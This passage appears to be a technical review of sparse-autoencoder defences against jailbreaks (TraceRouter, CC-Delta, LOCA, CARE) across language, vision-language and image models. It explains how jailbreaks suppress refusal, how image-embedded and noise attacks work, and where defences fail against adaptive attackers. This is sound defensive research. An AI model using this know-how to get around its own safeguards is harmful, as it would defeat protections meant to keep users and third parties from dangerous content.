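Shi and colleagues acknowledge part of this in an appendix to TraceRouter++. In their interpretation, the paths in language models help process harmfulness and contribute to refusal later in the model, but do not encode refusal directly. In the caption of the amplification table, they go further and attribute the safety gains in language and vision-language models to "refusal amplification". But the abstract still describes the method as redirecting "malicious semantic flows", and the conclusion treats all three kinds of model alike.

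They cite Zhao and colleagues' *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* for their interpretation. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) summarises that work as finding causal evidence that a model represents whether a request is harmful separately from whether to refuse it. A jailbreak can therefore prevent the refusal even when the model still represents the request as harmful. Kumar and Ahuja also cite the representation engineering paper by Zou and colleagues, which found that models correctly represented the request as harmful in 90% of successful jailbreaks.

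A model could still recognize a jailbreak request as harmful without refusing it. Suppose a model refuses whenever an internal signal of harm exceeds 5. A plain request for bomb instructions produces a signal of 8, a role-play version produces 4, and a recipe produces 0. A researcher could tell the role-play version from the recipe by the signal, but the model would answer both. Doubling the signal would restore the refusal without affecting the recipe, and suppressing it would make the model answer even the plain request.

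Arditi and colleagues, whose paper TraceRouter++ cites, found a single direction in activation space that controls refusal. Removing it stops a model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. Some researchers think this direction represents harmfulness itself, which would mean that jailbreaks work by hiding the harm from the model. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that this explanation is incomplete, because a model can represent the harm and still comply.

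The amplification test cannot distinguish a representation of harm from one of refusal, because it measures only whether an attack succeeds, and amplifying either should make attacks fail more often. A better test would amplify the path on harmless requests and separately ask the model whether each request is harmful. If the model refused a request for a recipe but still described it as harmless, the path would be acting on refusal, whereas if the model began to describe the recipe as dangerous, the path would be acting on the recognition of harm. Shi and colleagues do not report this test or the over-refusal rate under amplification.

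### The conflict with TraceRouter's own results

The original TraceRouter is supposed to suppress the path. TraceRouter++ reports that the original method has a success rate of 99.2% on LLaMA3-8B and 98.6% on LLaVA, but suppression in the amplification test gives 61.4% and 18.2%. On Stable Diffusion, both tests give 98.8%.

Shi and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. The unreported suppression factors might account for it, since a factor of 2 would reverse the path instead of removing it. But if weakening the path eliminates most of LLaVA's resistance, it would be surprising if reversing it made the model almost perfectly safe. It's still possible, because a model's response to an edit may not be linear.

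A negative factor would amplify the path, and amplification helped in the test. But it reached only 75.8% on LLaMA3-8B, so it would have to work much better at another strength to explain the 99.2%. The tests may also have used different paths. Shi and colleagues retuned the SAE for TraceRouter++, and tracing with a different SAE could select coordinates with a different effect.

The "hard intervention" that Shi and colleagues compare with realignment has success rates of 74.2% on LLaMA3-8B, 77.4% on LLaVA and 96.3% on Stable Diffusion. The first two are close to the results of amplification, and the third is close to the result of suppression. The work on "knowledge neurons" that they cite for this intervention sets neuron activations to zero in some experiments and doubles them in others. They may therefore have used whichever direction helped each model.

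If they did, an engineer applying such an intervention to a new model would have to find out which direction makes it safer, because the trace alone doesn't reveal this. The wrong choice could do serious harm, as LLaVA's drop to 18.2% shows.

### Why realignment towards harmless prompts might cause refusal

Realigning the path with harmless prompts raises the defense success rate on LLaMA3-8B to 99.5%. If the path carried the recognition that a request is harmful, realigning it should instead make the model treat a request for bomb instructions more like a request for a recipe and comply more often.

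When Shi and colleagues tested realignment at three times the normal strength, pushing the coordinates well past their harmless targets, the model refused 12.4% of harmless requests, compared with 3.2% when undefended. Oddly, moving from harmful values towards harmless ones and beyond on this path seems to make the model more likely to refuse.

One possible explanation is that realignment and suppression move many coordinates in opposite directions. The influence score doesn't compare harmful prompts with harmless ones, so the path may include coordinates that are more active on harmless prompts. Suppose a coordinate averages 2 on harmful prompts and 5 on harmless prompts, and that high values favour refusal. On a harmful prompt, suppression lowers the value from 2 to 0 and weakens refusal. Amplification by a factor of two raises it to 4, and realignment raises it to about 5. This would reproduce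 the order of the results on LLaMA3-8B.

However, it requires coordinates that favour refusal to be more active on prompts the model answers than on prompts it should refuse. This might happen if a coordinate favours refusal only in combination with others. Shi and colleagues could check this by publishing each path coordinate's average value on the harmful and harmless samples, which they need anyway to build the maps.

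Another possible explanation is that some successful defences are not refusals. The judging instructions in TraceRouter++ count an attack as blocked if the model refuses, redirects the user safely or gives only harmless information that nobody could act on. A model that no longer processes the harmful subject could answer a different, harmless question and still pass, which would fit the original idea that the method removes harmful content. But the examples in the paper are refusals, and this explanation doesn't account for the extra refusals of harmless requests at high strength. Reporting refusals and harmless answers separately would show how common each is.

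### CC-Delta

*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* proposes Context-Conditioned Delta Steering (CC-Delta), a defence that uses SAE features without tracing a path. CC-Delta makes a jailbreak resemble the same harmful request without the jailbreak around it, whereas TraceRouter++ makes it resemble a harmless prompt. Since an aligned model normally refuses the plain request, CC-Delta's target fits the recognition account much better.

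The method starts with pairs of prompts. One prompt contains only a harmful request, and the other contains the same words inside a jailbreak template. The researchers run the model on both and use an SAE to convert its activations into features. They look only at the tokens of the request, which are identical in the two prompts, and average each feature over those tokens:

d = average features of the request alone − average features of the same request inside the jailbreak

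If a feature averages 4 when the request appears alone and 1 when it appears inside a role-play, its d is 3. The request's wording is the same in both cases, so the difference reflects how the surrounding text changes the model's representation of the request.

The researchers then select features in three steps:

- They discard any feature that differs between the two prompts in more than 95% of pairs, since such a feature probably responds to the presence of a template in general.
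- They apply the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether the typical difference is zero without assuming a bell-shaped distribution. They also correct for the number of tests. The smallest SAE has about 65,000 features, so a 5% threshold without correction could admit more than 3,000 of them by chance.
- They rank the remaining features by the size of the median difference divided by its standard deviation, which favours consistent changes and removes the influence of each feature's scale.

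The last step avoids a weakness of TraceRouter's ranking, in which rescaling a feature can change its rank. The selection also uses the median instead of the mean, so it is less likely to pick a feature because of rare but large differences.

While the model runs, CC-Delta adds the average difference for each selected feature, multiplied by a strength α, to the SAE's hidden layer. It decodes the result and adds back whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. The terms for the original features cancel, which leaves

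h_new = h + α W_dec Δ

where Δ holds the average differences for the selected features and zeros for the rest. The researchers can calculate α W_dec Δ in advance, so the deployed model needs no SAE and only adds one fixed vector at one layer. This should take far less time than TraceRouter++'s maps, which slow each request by 29%.

The formula also shows that "steering in SAE space" here means applying an ordinary steering vector. The SAE is used only to choose which components go into that vector, and the experiments test whether this produces a better vector than comparing activations directly.

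### How CC-Delta compares with dense steering

The researchers tested CC-Delta on Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, using SAEs that other groups had trained and published. They applied twelve fixed jailbreaks to each of 808 harmful requests and kept half of the requests for testing. They learned the features from 2,020 pairs of prompts that covered only five of the jailbreaks, all templates. The other seven, six of which rewrite the request, tested whether the defence transfers to new methods. A thirteenth attack, PAIR, uses another language model to revise the prompt over up to twenty rounds in response to the target's answers.

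The closest comparison is with Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), which also adds an average difference at the same layer but calculates it directly from the activations. Researchers call this dense steering because nearly every coordinate contributes. The paper compares how well the two methods preserve knowledge, instruction following and fluency as they make each of four models safer. CC-Delta does better in eleven of the twelve comparisons, and the methods tie on Llama-3.1-8B's knowledge score.

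CC-Delta also gives a better trade-off than CAA on attacks that the researchers left out of the training data. This holds on all four models, both for the seven fixed attacks and for PAIR. Llama-3.1-8B loses much of its usefulness before CAA blocks the unseen attacks.

CC-Delta also outperforms Linear-AcT, the straight-line transport method of Rodríguez and colleagues, when both use the same training data. This is relevant to TraceRouter++ because its realignment closely resembles Linear-AcT. Three researchers worked on both CC-Delta and Linear-AcT, so they had little reason to choose weak settings for the latter. But Linear-AcT transports activations throughout the model, so the result doesn't show how transport would perform on a small, well-chosen path.

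Training-based defences remain competitive. Latent adversarial training fine-tunes a model to behave safely while the developer disturbs its internal activations. It makes Llama-3.1-8B about as safe as CC-Delta does, but it does more damage. On the other three models, it reaches higher peak safety than CC-Delta. It uses about twice as much training data, and its strength cannot be adjusted after training.

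To find out why CC-Delta works, the researchers removed parts of its selection procedure on Llama-3.1-8B. The trade-off between safety and usefulness worsened when they compared whole prompts instead of matching tokens, and when they ranked features by size without the statistical tests. Making both changes left the model safe but largely useless. Matching tokens did not help CAA, whose safety stopped improving as the steering grew stronger. The benefit therefore comes from combining matched tokens and statistical tests with SAE features, and an SAE alone does not guarantee a good defence.

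CC-Delta mainly weakens instruction following, which falls roughly in proportion to the gain in safety, while the knowledge score often hardly changes. TraceRouter may therefore weaken language models more than reported, because a knowledge test and a set of harmless prompts may miss the ability that suffers most. Shi and colleagues could check this with IFEval, the instruction-following test that the CC-Delta researchers used.

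No study compares CC-Delta directly with TraceRouter, and their published results can't establish which is safer because the models, attacks and scoring rules differ. CC-Delta shows that a defence can use SAE features at a single layer to block a range of jailbreaks without tracing a path. Other studies have found SAE features that raise or lower a model's tendency to refuse.

### Whether different jailbreaks need different changes

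TraceRouter and CC-Delta each apply the same intervention to every prompt. This works best if all jailbreaks affect the model in similar ways. Kumar and Ahuja suspect they do not, and their method, LOCA, looks for the few internal changes that explain why a particular jailbreak succeeded.

LOCA takes a plain request that the model refuses and a jailbreak version that it answers. It matches the tokens of the two prompts by repeating or skipping tokens of the plain request until the lengths agree. For each token and each SAE direction v, it then estimates what would happen if the jailbreak's value along v changed to the plain request's value:

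estimated effect = (g · v) × ((h_plain − h_jailbreak) · v)

Here g is the gradient of the difference between the model's predictions for the first token of its reply on the two prompts. LOCA makes the change with the most negative estimate, which should bring the predictions closest together, then recalculates the estimates and repeats, for up to 20 changes. Marks and colleagues estimate a feature's effect in a similar way, but LOCA's recalculation accounts for how earlier changes affect later ones.

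On Llama-3.1-8B, Kumar and Ahuja's method, LOCA, restored refusal with about six to eight changes on average in the early layers. On Gemma-3-27B, it needed about nine, and only from layer 36 onwards. Two earlier methods adapted for comparison often failed even after 20 changes. Kumar and Ahuja count a refusal as restored when the reply's first token matches that of a refusal. This test is convenient but imperfect, because a reply can begin like a refusal and then comply.

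In one example, an AutoDAN prompt tells the model to operate in a "Developer Mode" and asks how to acquire firearms illegally. At layer 11 of Llama-3.1-8B, strengthening a feature that responds to harmful requests and weakening one that responds to harmless requests for code was together enough to restore refusal. The prompt apparently worked by hiding the harm and making the request look like ordinary programming.

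The explanation was less clear at layer 3, where LOCA made five changes. Most weakened features connected with harmless text, but the last strengthened a feature that responds to harmless questions. Kumar and Ahuja suspect that they misunderstood that feature. The meaning of an SAE direction can remain uncertain even when experiments show that it affects refusal.

The example supports the recognition account, since restoring a representation of harm helped restore refusal. It also shows why a defence may need to both amplify that representation and weaken any misleading signs of harmlessness that a jailbreak adds.

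Kumar and Ahuja do not measure in the main text whether jailbreak strategies differ systematically. They support that claim by citing Zhao and colleagues and a 2025 paper by Kirch and colleagues, which found that different strategies bypass refusal through different mechanisms. Kumar and Ahuja's own data includes attacks from 35 methods, so they could test the claim further by grouping the explanations by method and checking whether, for instance, role-plays repeatedly affect the same features while automatically generated strings affect others.

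Comparing CC-Delta with LOCA indirectly supports the idea that prompts differ. CC-Delta usually needs tens or hundreds of features for a strong defence, while LOCA needs only a handful of changes for one prompt. A fixed defence may need more because it has to cover many different cases. But LOCA also has an easier task, since it can choose the token for each change and use the plain request as a guide, which a deployed defence doesn't have.

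A fixed intervention may work even though jailbreaks differ. CC-Delta learned from five templates and still helped against rewritten requests, and TraceRouter blocked all five kinds of attack in its main tests. Several jailbreak mechanisms may affect the same later step, where one change could restore refusal however the jailbreak began. LOCA offers some evidence about where that step might be. In the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, its changes fell mostly on the user's request, but by the middle layers they had shifted towards the tokens that the chat format adds between the request and the model's reply. A fixed defence might do less damage if it acted mainly on those tokens, but neither TraceRouter paper tests an intervention limited to particular token positions.

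## Vision-language models: instructions hidden in images

A vision-language model takes images as part of its input, so a defence must also handle tokens that do not stand for words. Shi and colleagues report near-perfect results on such models but do not make clear how their method handles the image tokens.

### How a picture reaches the language model

LLaVA-1.5-7B cuts a picture into 576 square patches. Its image encoder turns each patch into 1,024 numbers. The conversion module expands these to 4,096 numbers to match the width of the activations in the language model (the decoder). Each patch becomes one image token, which need not resemble the token for any word. A printed word may span several patches, each showing parts of a few letters, so the decoder has to combine information from their tokens to recognize the word.

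FigStep, a set of attacks published in 2025, puts harmful requests in images. One image shows the heading "List of tools to secretly monitor someone's online activities", and the typed text, which is harmless on its own, only asks the model to fill in the items. Developers mostly use typed requests to train models to refuse, so the training may hardly have covered harmful requests in images.

### What the papers specify about images

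According to Shi and colleagues, TraceRouter captures harmful content as it moves "from the visual encoder to the language decoder", but neither of their papers specifies whether the SAE is in the encoder or the decoder. The SAE size they report implies activations with 768 coordinates, which matches neither LLaVA's image encoder (1,024) nor its decoder (4,096). The SAE is more likely to be in the decoder, because the method also blocks typed attacks, which never pass through the image encoder.

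The onset score is also hard to apply to pictures, because the typed part of a FigStep attack contains no sensitive modifier to score.

An engineer could compute the score with typed harmful prompts and an ordinary picture, but would have to decide whether image tokens count as "unrelated" tokens. Counting them would dilute the measure of contextual disturbance. If the same picture comes before both prompts in a pair, causal masking means that each image token adds zero. Six unrelated text tokens with an average change of 0.2 would give a disturbance of 0.2 by themselves, but only about 0.002 when averaged with 576 image tokens.

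The simplest solution is to ignore the image tokens and choose the layer from text alone. The defence could still work on images if the decoder represents words in an image and typed words similarly by the time processing reaches the path. The high scores on FigStep fit this explanation. A direct test would trace one path from typed requests and another from the same requests shown as images, then count the coordinates the two paths share.

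### Results on FigStep

FigStep covers ten topics, and the scores without a defence are consistent with 50 pictures per topic. In TraceRouter++, Shi and colleagues compare their two methods with several older ones. SafePTR, a 2025 method by Chen and colleagues, generally comes closest. It prunes suspect tokens inside the model and later restores harmless information. The table gives defence success rates, and the average in brackets leaves out legal opinion, financial advice and health consultation.

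| Model | Undefended | SafePTR | TraceRouter | TraceRouter++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 49.0% (28.3%) | 98.4% (97.7%) | 98.6% (98.5%) | 99.4% (99.3%) |
| MiniGPT-4-7B | 46.6% (26.3%) | 96.4% (94.9%) | 98.6% (97.9%) | 99.6% (99.4%) |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 45.6% (24.0%) | 90.2% (86.3%) | 94.4% (92.2%) | 96.0% (94.6%) |

On LLaVA, TraceRouter++ beats SafePTR by one point. If the test has 500 pictures, that is about 3 failures for TraceRouter++ and 8 for SafePTR. Shi and colleagues call the older methods' rates "reported", so they may have copied those rates from earlier work, and a difference in how responses were judged could explain a gap this small. On DeepSeek-VL2, the gap is 5.8 points, which would be about 20 failures against 49. That is much better evidence of an improvement.

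The first paper reports 99.6% for the original TraceRouter on LLaVA, slightly above its successor's score. It also reports 99.6% for LLaVA on a different benchmark, MM-SafetyBench, where circuit breakers reach 97.3%. Shi and colleagues do not list MM-SafetyBench among their datasets, so one of the two benchmark labels may be wrong.

Legal opinion, financial advice and health consultation raise every average in the table. Without any defence, LLaVA scores 100% on the first two and 92% on the third. The judges would usually pass general advice about taxes or diet as harmless, so these scores probably don't mean that LLaVA refuses the requests. Without these topics, the undefended models score much lower, and the gap between SafePTR and TraceRouter++ on DeepSeek-VL2 widens from 5.8 to 8.3 points.

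These topics also make it harder to explain why suppressing the path lowered LLaVA's score to 18.2%. That experiment probably used FigStep, since it has the same undefended score, 49.0%. The three topics alone contribute 29.2 points to the undefended average, so suppression must have made some replies on these topics harmful too. A loss of refusal doesn't easily explain that, because the model was probably answering most of those requests anyway.

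DeepSeek-VL2's remaining failures with TraceRouter++ are mostly on serious topics. The defense blocks 89.2% of malware requests, up from 2% without it, and 90.0% of requests about physical harm and privacy violations.

### Results on JailbreakV-28K

In the part of JailbreakV-28K that Shi and colleagues use, the attack is in the typed text, which uses a template, persuasion or a logical trick. The accompanying picture is random noise, a blank image, a nature photograph or an image made by Stable Diffusion. This tests whether a defence against typed jailbreaks still works when the model also processes a picture.

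| Model | Undefended | SafePTR | TraceRouter | TraceRouter++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 48.3% | 98.7% | 97.5% | 98.8% |
| MiniGPT-4-7B | 41.7% | 87.4% | 95.3% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 27.3% | 89.9% | 92.7% | 94.1% |

On LLaVA, TraceRouter++ leads SafePTR by 0.1 points overall, and the original TraceRouter does worse than SafePTR. SafePTR and TraceRouter++ block every persuasion and logic attack, so they differ only on template attacks, where SafePTR averages 96.1% and TraceRouter++ 96.5%. LLaVA is therefore a poor model for deciding which defence is better.

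The gap between TraceRouter++ and SafePTR is again larger on DeepSeek-VL2, at 4.2 points, but it depends on the picture. TraceRouter++ leads by 6.9 points with Stable Diffusion images and 7.8 with nature photographs, compared with 2.1 for blank images and 0.2 for noise. SafePTR works on individual tokens, and the dangerous ones may be harder to find when the picture has content of its own.

A defence can do well on this test and still fail on FigStep. AdaShield, which adds a protective prompt, raises DeepSeek-VL2's score on JailbreakV-28K from 27.3% to 85.6%, but the model scores only 48.2% on FigStep, less than three points more than it does undefended. TraceRouter++ scores at least 94% on both tests with all three models, which is better evidence for the method than its narrow lead on LLaVA.

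### The cost on MMBench

Shi and colleagues measure the loss of general ability on MMBench, a multiple-choice test of questions about pictures. The results from TraceRouter++ are:

| Model | Undefended | TraceRouter | TraceRouter++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 47.5% | 47.2% | 47.4% |
| MiniGPT-4-7B | 16.0% | 15.2% | 15.5% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 78.7% | 78.3% | 78.6% |

The first paper reports an undefended score of 23.78% for MiniGPT-4, while the second reports 16.0%, and Shi and colleagues do not explain the change. The measured performance loss from the original TraceRouter on this model also differs, at 0.29 points in the first paper and 0.8 in the second. A change in the test setup could explain both differences.

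Shi and colleagues acknowledge that MiniGPT-4's result is weak evidence, since a model that already fails most questions has little ability to lose. They therefore added DeepSeek-VL2, whose score fell by 0.1 points, the most convincing result in the table.

However, they measure over-refusal only on language models. A defended vision-language model might refuse harmless pictures of text, such as a list headed "Steps to bake a cake" with blank items to fill in. MMBench probably wouldn't reveal this. A harmless version of FigStep would test it directly and be easy to make.

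### CARE: finding the layers

*Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models* (Fu, Lou and colleagues, CVPR 2026) describes CARE, another defence that acts inside the model. CARE needs no SAE and selects what to change using both images and text. Fu, Lou and colleagues tested it on two newer models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision.

They first blocked a few layers at a time and measured the attack success rate, the share of attacks that produce harmful output. The rate rose most when they blocked layers 12–14 of Qwen2.5-VL or layers 16–18 of LLaVA-OneVision. Within those layers, disabling the feed-forward network, the part of a layer that processes each token separately, raised the rate more than disabling attention.

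In the experiment, the model became less safe without these layers, so they were probably helping it recognise or refuse harmful requests. Fu and colleagues instead describe the layers as containing pathways for unsafe behaviour. LLaVA-1.5 also became less safe when Shi and colleagues suppressed its path.

Fu and colleagues also measured how well each layer separates 500 jailbreak benchmark samples from 500 samples of MM-Vet, a test of open-ended questions about pictures. In LLaVA-OneVision, separation peaked at layer 17. This agrees with the blocking experiment, but the two sets of prompts differ in length, style and purpose as well as harmfulness, so the peak may partly reflect those other differences.

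### CARE: changing the activations

CARE next selects the tokens from which to learn. For each image token i and text token j, it computes a similarity

K_ij = exp(−‖v_i − t_j‖² / median)

where v_i and t_j are the two tokens' activations and the median is that of all the squared distances. A pair at the median distance gets 0.37, and identical activations get 1. CARE subtracts the average similarity, squares the results and adds them up for each image token. It scores text tokens by a similar comparison with one another, then keeps the top eighth of the tokens. The score identifies image tokens with a distinctive relation to the text, which need not be the harmful ones.

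CARE then looks for directions in which activations vary much more on harmful inputs than on harmless ones. With C_m and C_b as the covariance matrices for harmful and harmless inputs, it solves

C_m u = λ C_b u

and keeps the 256 directions u with the largest λ, which is the ratio of the two variances. Suppose an activation has two independent coordinates, with variances of 9 and 16 on harmful inputs and 1 and 16 on harmless ones. The ratios are 9 and 1, so CARE picks the first coordinate, even though the second varies more on harmful inputs. TraceRouter's influence score lacks this comparison with harmless inputs.

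However, CARE subtracts each group's average before computing the variances, so it can miss directions that separate the groups perfectly. For example, if a coordinate takes the values 4, 5 and 6 on harmful inputs and −1, 0 and 1 on harmless ones, the two variances are equal and the ratio is 1. Most steering methods would use the difference between the two averages.

Finally, CARE removes the chosen directions from the output of the feed-forward network and replaces them with a harmless value:

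h′ = P h + β (I − P) h_benign, where P = I − U Uᵀ

The columns of U are the chosen directions, I is the identity matrix, and β sets how much of the harmless activation to put back. In the example, an activation of (3, 4) becomes (0.5, 4) if β is 1 and the first coordinate of the harmless activation is 0.5.

The formula removes the directions completely only if they are at right angles to each other and each has length one. The published procedure doesn't guarantee this, because it scales each direction by the harmless variance. In the example, if that variance were 4 instead of 1, the direction would have length 0.5 and P would remove only a quarter of the first coordinate. A standard rescaling step would fix this.

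CARE computes the correction twice, once with directions learned from image tokens and once with directions from text tokens. It then averages the two results, giving more weight to the correction that changes the activation more. If the image correction changes the activation by 3 and the text correction changes it by 1, the weights are 3/4 and 1/4.

### CARE's results

CARE lowers attack success on JailbreakV from 45.71% to 7.03% for LLaVA-OneVision and from 20.00% to 6.55% for Qwen2.5-VL. The best older method in the comparison reaches 10.37% and 9.47%. On MM-SafetyBench, CARE lowers attack success for both models from about 36% to about 9%.

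The size of the first improvement is uncertain because Fu and colleagues report two different attack success rates for the undefended LLaVA-OneVision on JailbreakV. The rate in a second table is 22.03%, less than half the figure in the main table. With CARE, the rate is 7.03% in both tables, so CARE cuts successful attacks by 85% according to the main table or 68% according to the second.

CARE's figures aren't directly comparable with TraceRouter's, because the models and judges differ. CARE does, however, face a kind of attack that Shi and colleagues never try on vision-language models, in which the attacker adds noise to an ordinary photograph. Projected gradient descent (PGD) changes the pixels in small steps, each chosen to make a harmful reply more likely. A limit κ caps the change to any pixel, where 64/255 means a quarter of the full brightness range. These are the attack success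 rates for the version with harmful instructions on LLaVA-OneVision:

| Limit on pixel changes | Undefended | CARE |
|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 62.98% | 17.35% |
| 32/255 | 63.73% | 11.13% |
| 64/255 | 65.15% | 8.46% |
| None | 67.37% | 13.94% |

CARE blocks most of these attacks, but the results don't show how well it would work against an attacker who knew about it. Fu and colleagues do not describe optimising the noise with CARE switched on. They probably optimised it against the undefended model and then tested whether it also worked against CARE, because the attack succeeds half as often with a noise limit of 64/255 as with 16/255. An attacker with a larger limit can use any noise that a smaller limit allows, so a well-optimised attack on the defended model should succeed at least as often at the larger limit.

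The supplement to *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models* adds two other ways of optimising the noise. With CARE, both attacks succeed less than 15% of the time, compared with 56–89% on the undefended models. These attacks are generally stronger, but they leave the same question open.

In another experiment, attack success on Qwen2.5-VL without the image directions rose from 4.60% to 46.13% when the attacker used noise to provoke toxic replies. It rose only from 6.55% to 10.71% on JailbreakV, where much of the attack is in the text. A defence built from text alone may therefore handle typed attacks but fail against noise. TraceRouter's success on FigStep doesn't rule out this weakness, because the decoder can read FigStep's printed sentences, while optimised noise contains no words.

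CARE's side effects seem larger than TraceRouter's. Fu and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-VL lost about 1% on MMBench and 5.73% on MM-Vet, which requires written answers. These figures are rough because they come from only 200 MMBench questions and 100 MM-Vet questions. In their supplement, refusals on a set of harmless but difficult requests also rose from 15.09% to 21.9%. Shi and colleagues might have found similar losses if they had used tests like these.

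### Whether one early layer is enough

TraceRouter starts at the first peak of its onset score, while in CARE's experiments, intervening in the middle layers worked best. On LLaVA-OneVision, Fu and colleagues found an average attack success rate of 21.7% when they intervened in the middle layers, 26.8% in the early layers and 23.8% in the late layers. On Qwen2.5-VL, the rates were 11.5%, 12.1% and 13.8% for the middle, early and late layers. The middle layers' advantage over the early ones was 5.1 points on the first model but only 0.6 points on the second.

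The two approaches don't necessarily conflict. TraceRouter alters coordinates in every layer from the onset onwards, so an early start still covers the middle layers. CARE acts in only a few layers, so those layers have to be chosen well. Covering the layers where the decoder detects harm may also explain why the early start did better than a later one on LLaVA-1.5.

Pictures are another reason to doubt that one onset layer suits every attack. The decoder receives a typed word as a token with a learned meaning, but it may need several layers to assemble a word in a picture from image patches. If harmful meaning appears at layer 4 for typed requests and layer 10 for requests in pictures, a trace that starts at layer 4 would begin too early for the pictures. Its source coordinates might then carry nothing harmful from the picture, and the defence would depend on later coordinates that both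 kinds of request share. Shi and colleagues could check this by finding the first layer where harmful and harmless requests can be told apart, both for typed requests and for the same words in pictures.

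## Image generators: suppressing a concept before the picture is made

Most image generators cannot refuse a request, so a defence has to keep prohibited content out of the picture. Before Stable Diffusion 1.4 generates a picture, TraceRouter alters the numbers that represent the prompt.

### How the prompt reaches the picture

Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses the text encoder from CLIP, a pair of networks trained to give a picture and its caption similar representations. The encoder finishes processing the prompt before the model starts generating the image.

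A second network, the denoiser, then works on a compressed version of the picture that starts as pure noise. At each step it estimates the noise that remains, and a sampling rule removes some of it:

z_(t−1) = F(z_t, ε(z_t, t, E(c)), t)

Here z_t is the compressed picture at step t, E(c) is the encoder's output for the prompt c, ε is the noise estimate and F is the sampling rule. The steps count down to zero, often from 50, and a decoder then turns z_0 into pixels.

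The denoiser uses the prompt through cross-attention, in which positions in the picture take information from the prompt's tokens:

softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The queries Q come from the picture, the keys K and values V come from the text, and d is the width of the attention head. For the prompt "a red car by a lake", the positions where the car is forming may take most of their information from "red" and "car". Every step uses the same E(c), so changing it once affects the whole process.

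### What an edit to the encoder can reach

Shi and colleagues state in TraceRouter++ that they compute the onset score for Stable Diffusion 1.4 over the 12 blocks of the text encoder, not the layers of the denoiser. Their tracing algorithm uses the same numbering and continues from the onset layer to the last one, which implies that the path ends at block 12 and that the defence does not modify the denoiser.

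Shi and colleagues point out in the first paper that generators with the same frozen encoder should therefore be able to share the path as well as the SAE, even if their denoisers differ. They don't report testing this. Another denoiser might respond differently to the altered encoding, so an engineer would still need to check the results.

Because the defence acts on the encoder, it cannot block content that does not depend on the encoder. Many programs let the user supply a starting picture, which reaches the denoiser by a separate route. Someone could also fine-tune the denoiser on pornography until it draws nudity for ordinary prompts. The defence also cannot react to anything that appears during denoising, because it runs before denoising starts.

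### Results on Stable Diffusion 1.4

The two papers use three benchmarks. The prompts in I2P come from real users and often do not name the prohibited content. Shi and colleagues use its nudity and violence subsets.

Ring-A-Bell and P4D search for adversarial prompts. Ring-A-Bell compares a text encoder's output for prompts with and without a concept. It adds the difference to the encoding of a new prompt, then searches for tokens that produce a similar encoding. It doesn't need access to the defended generator. P4D searches for a prompt that makes a protected denoiser behave the way an unprotected one does when given a plainly harmful prompt, so it normally optimises against a particular defence.

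The comparison of defence success rates includes two older methods. RECE edits the model's weights, and SNCE is the single-neuron method of He and colleagues.

| Defence | I2P nudity | I2P violence | Ring-A-Bell | P4D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.2% | 59.9% | 16.9% | 1.3% |
| RECE | 93.7% | 85.8% | 86.6% | 35.3% |
| SNCE | 98.5% | 82.3% | 93.7% | 57.4% |
| TraceRouter, first paper | 99.2% | 93.6% | 98.7% | 74.8% |
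| TraceRouter, second paper | 98.8% | 93.2% | 96.5% | 73.5% |
| TraceRouter++ | 99.3% | 96.1% | 98.0% | 76.0% |

The undefended model produces no detectable nudity for 82.2% of the I2P nudity prompts, which leaves little room to tell good defences apart. P4D is a much harder test, and about a quarter of its attempts still succeed against each version of TraceRouter.

Neither paper states whether the researchers optimised the P4D and Ring-A-Bell prompts against TraceRouter. The only attack Shi and colleagues describe as adapted to their defence targets language models. The older methods' scores are also identical in both papers, and Shi and colleagues call some of them "reported" results, which suggests that the researchers used a fixed set of prompts from earlier work. If so, the P4D prompts were made to defeat other defences, and an attacker who ran P4D against TraceRouter itself would probably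 succeed more often.

TraceRouter++ improves on the original most clearly for violence, where it cuts the failure rate from 6.8% to 3.9%. Its gains on P4D and Ring-A-Bell are no larger than the original's standard deviation over five runs.

### SNCE, the single-neuron rival

SNCE removes a concept by suppressing a single "neuron", which is one feature of an SAE trained on text encodings. In TraceRouter's first stage, Shi and colleagues choose features using a weighted frequency score, and they cite SNCE as its source.

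SNCE trails TraceRouter by 0.7 points on I2P nudity but by 17.4 points on P4D. Shi and colleagues attribute such gaps to harmful meaning that bypasses the suppressed unit. The results do show that suppressing one feature lets some harmful prompts through, and that TraceRouter blocks some of these.

They don't show that these openings run through several layers, because TraceRouter also makes a larger edit than SNCE and reverses the sign of the activations. Harmful meaning could also be spread over several features in one layer, in which case SNCE would miss some of it even without a path across layers.

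*Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) offers some support for this last possibility. In its tests of SAEs inside the image network, suppressing feature 4913 was enough to remove nudity, but suppressing a single feature was never enough to fully remove the concept "church". Violence may be more like "church", because it covers weapons, wounds and fighting. This would fit the table, where SNCE trails TraceRouter by 11.3 points on I2P violence and even does worse than RECE.

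*Concept Steerers* is another problem for the path account because it matches TraceRouter on I2P without a path, acting at just one layer of the same text encoder. Its nudity rate is 0.36%, slightly below the 0.7% with TraceRouter++. The comparison is reasonably fair because the undefended rate is the same in both studies, although the SAE's training data included I2P prompts.

A closer test of tracing would start from the same features and vary only the steps after selection. *OrthoEraser* (2026) would be close to the right baseline, because it uses the same attention score and feature ranking as TraceRouter but then applies an orthogonal projection. Shi and colleagues do not include it in their comparison.

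### CLIP score and FID

Shi and colleagues measure damage to harmless pictures using prompts from MS COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. The CLIP score is the cosine similarity between CLIP's representations of a picture and its prompt, usually multiplied by 100. The undefended model's score of 31.34 therefore corresponds to a similarity of about 0.31. The score measures how well the picture matches the prompt, but a defence could change a face or rearrange a room without lowering the score much.

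TraceRouter lowers the CLIP score by 0.07 in the first paper and by 0.59 in the second, from the same starting value. TraceRouter++ lowers it by 0.26, which is less than half the second paper's figure for TraceRouter but almost four times the first paper's.

Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares two sets of pictures. An image-recognition network turns each picture into a list of numbers, and the formula compares the averages μ and covariance matrices Σ of the two sets:

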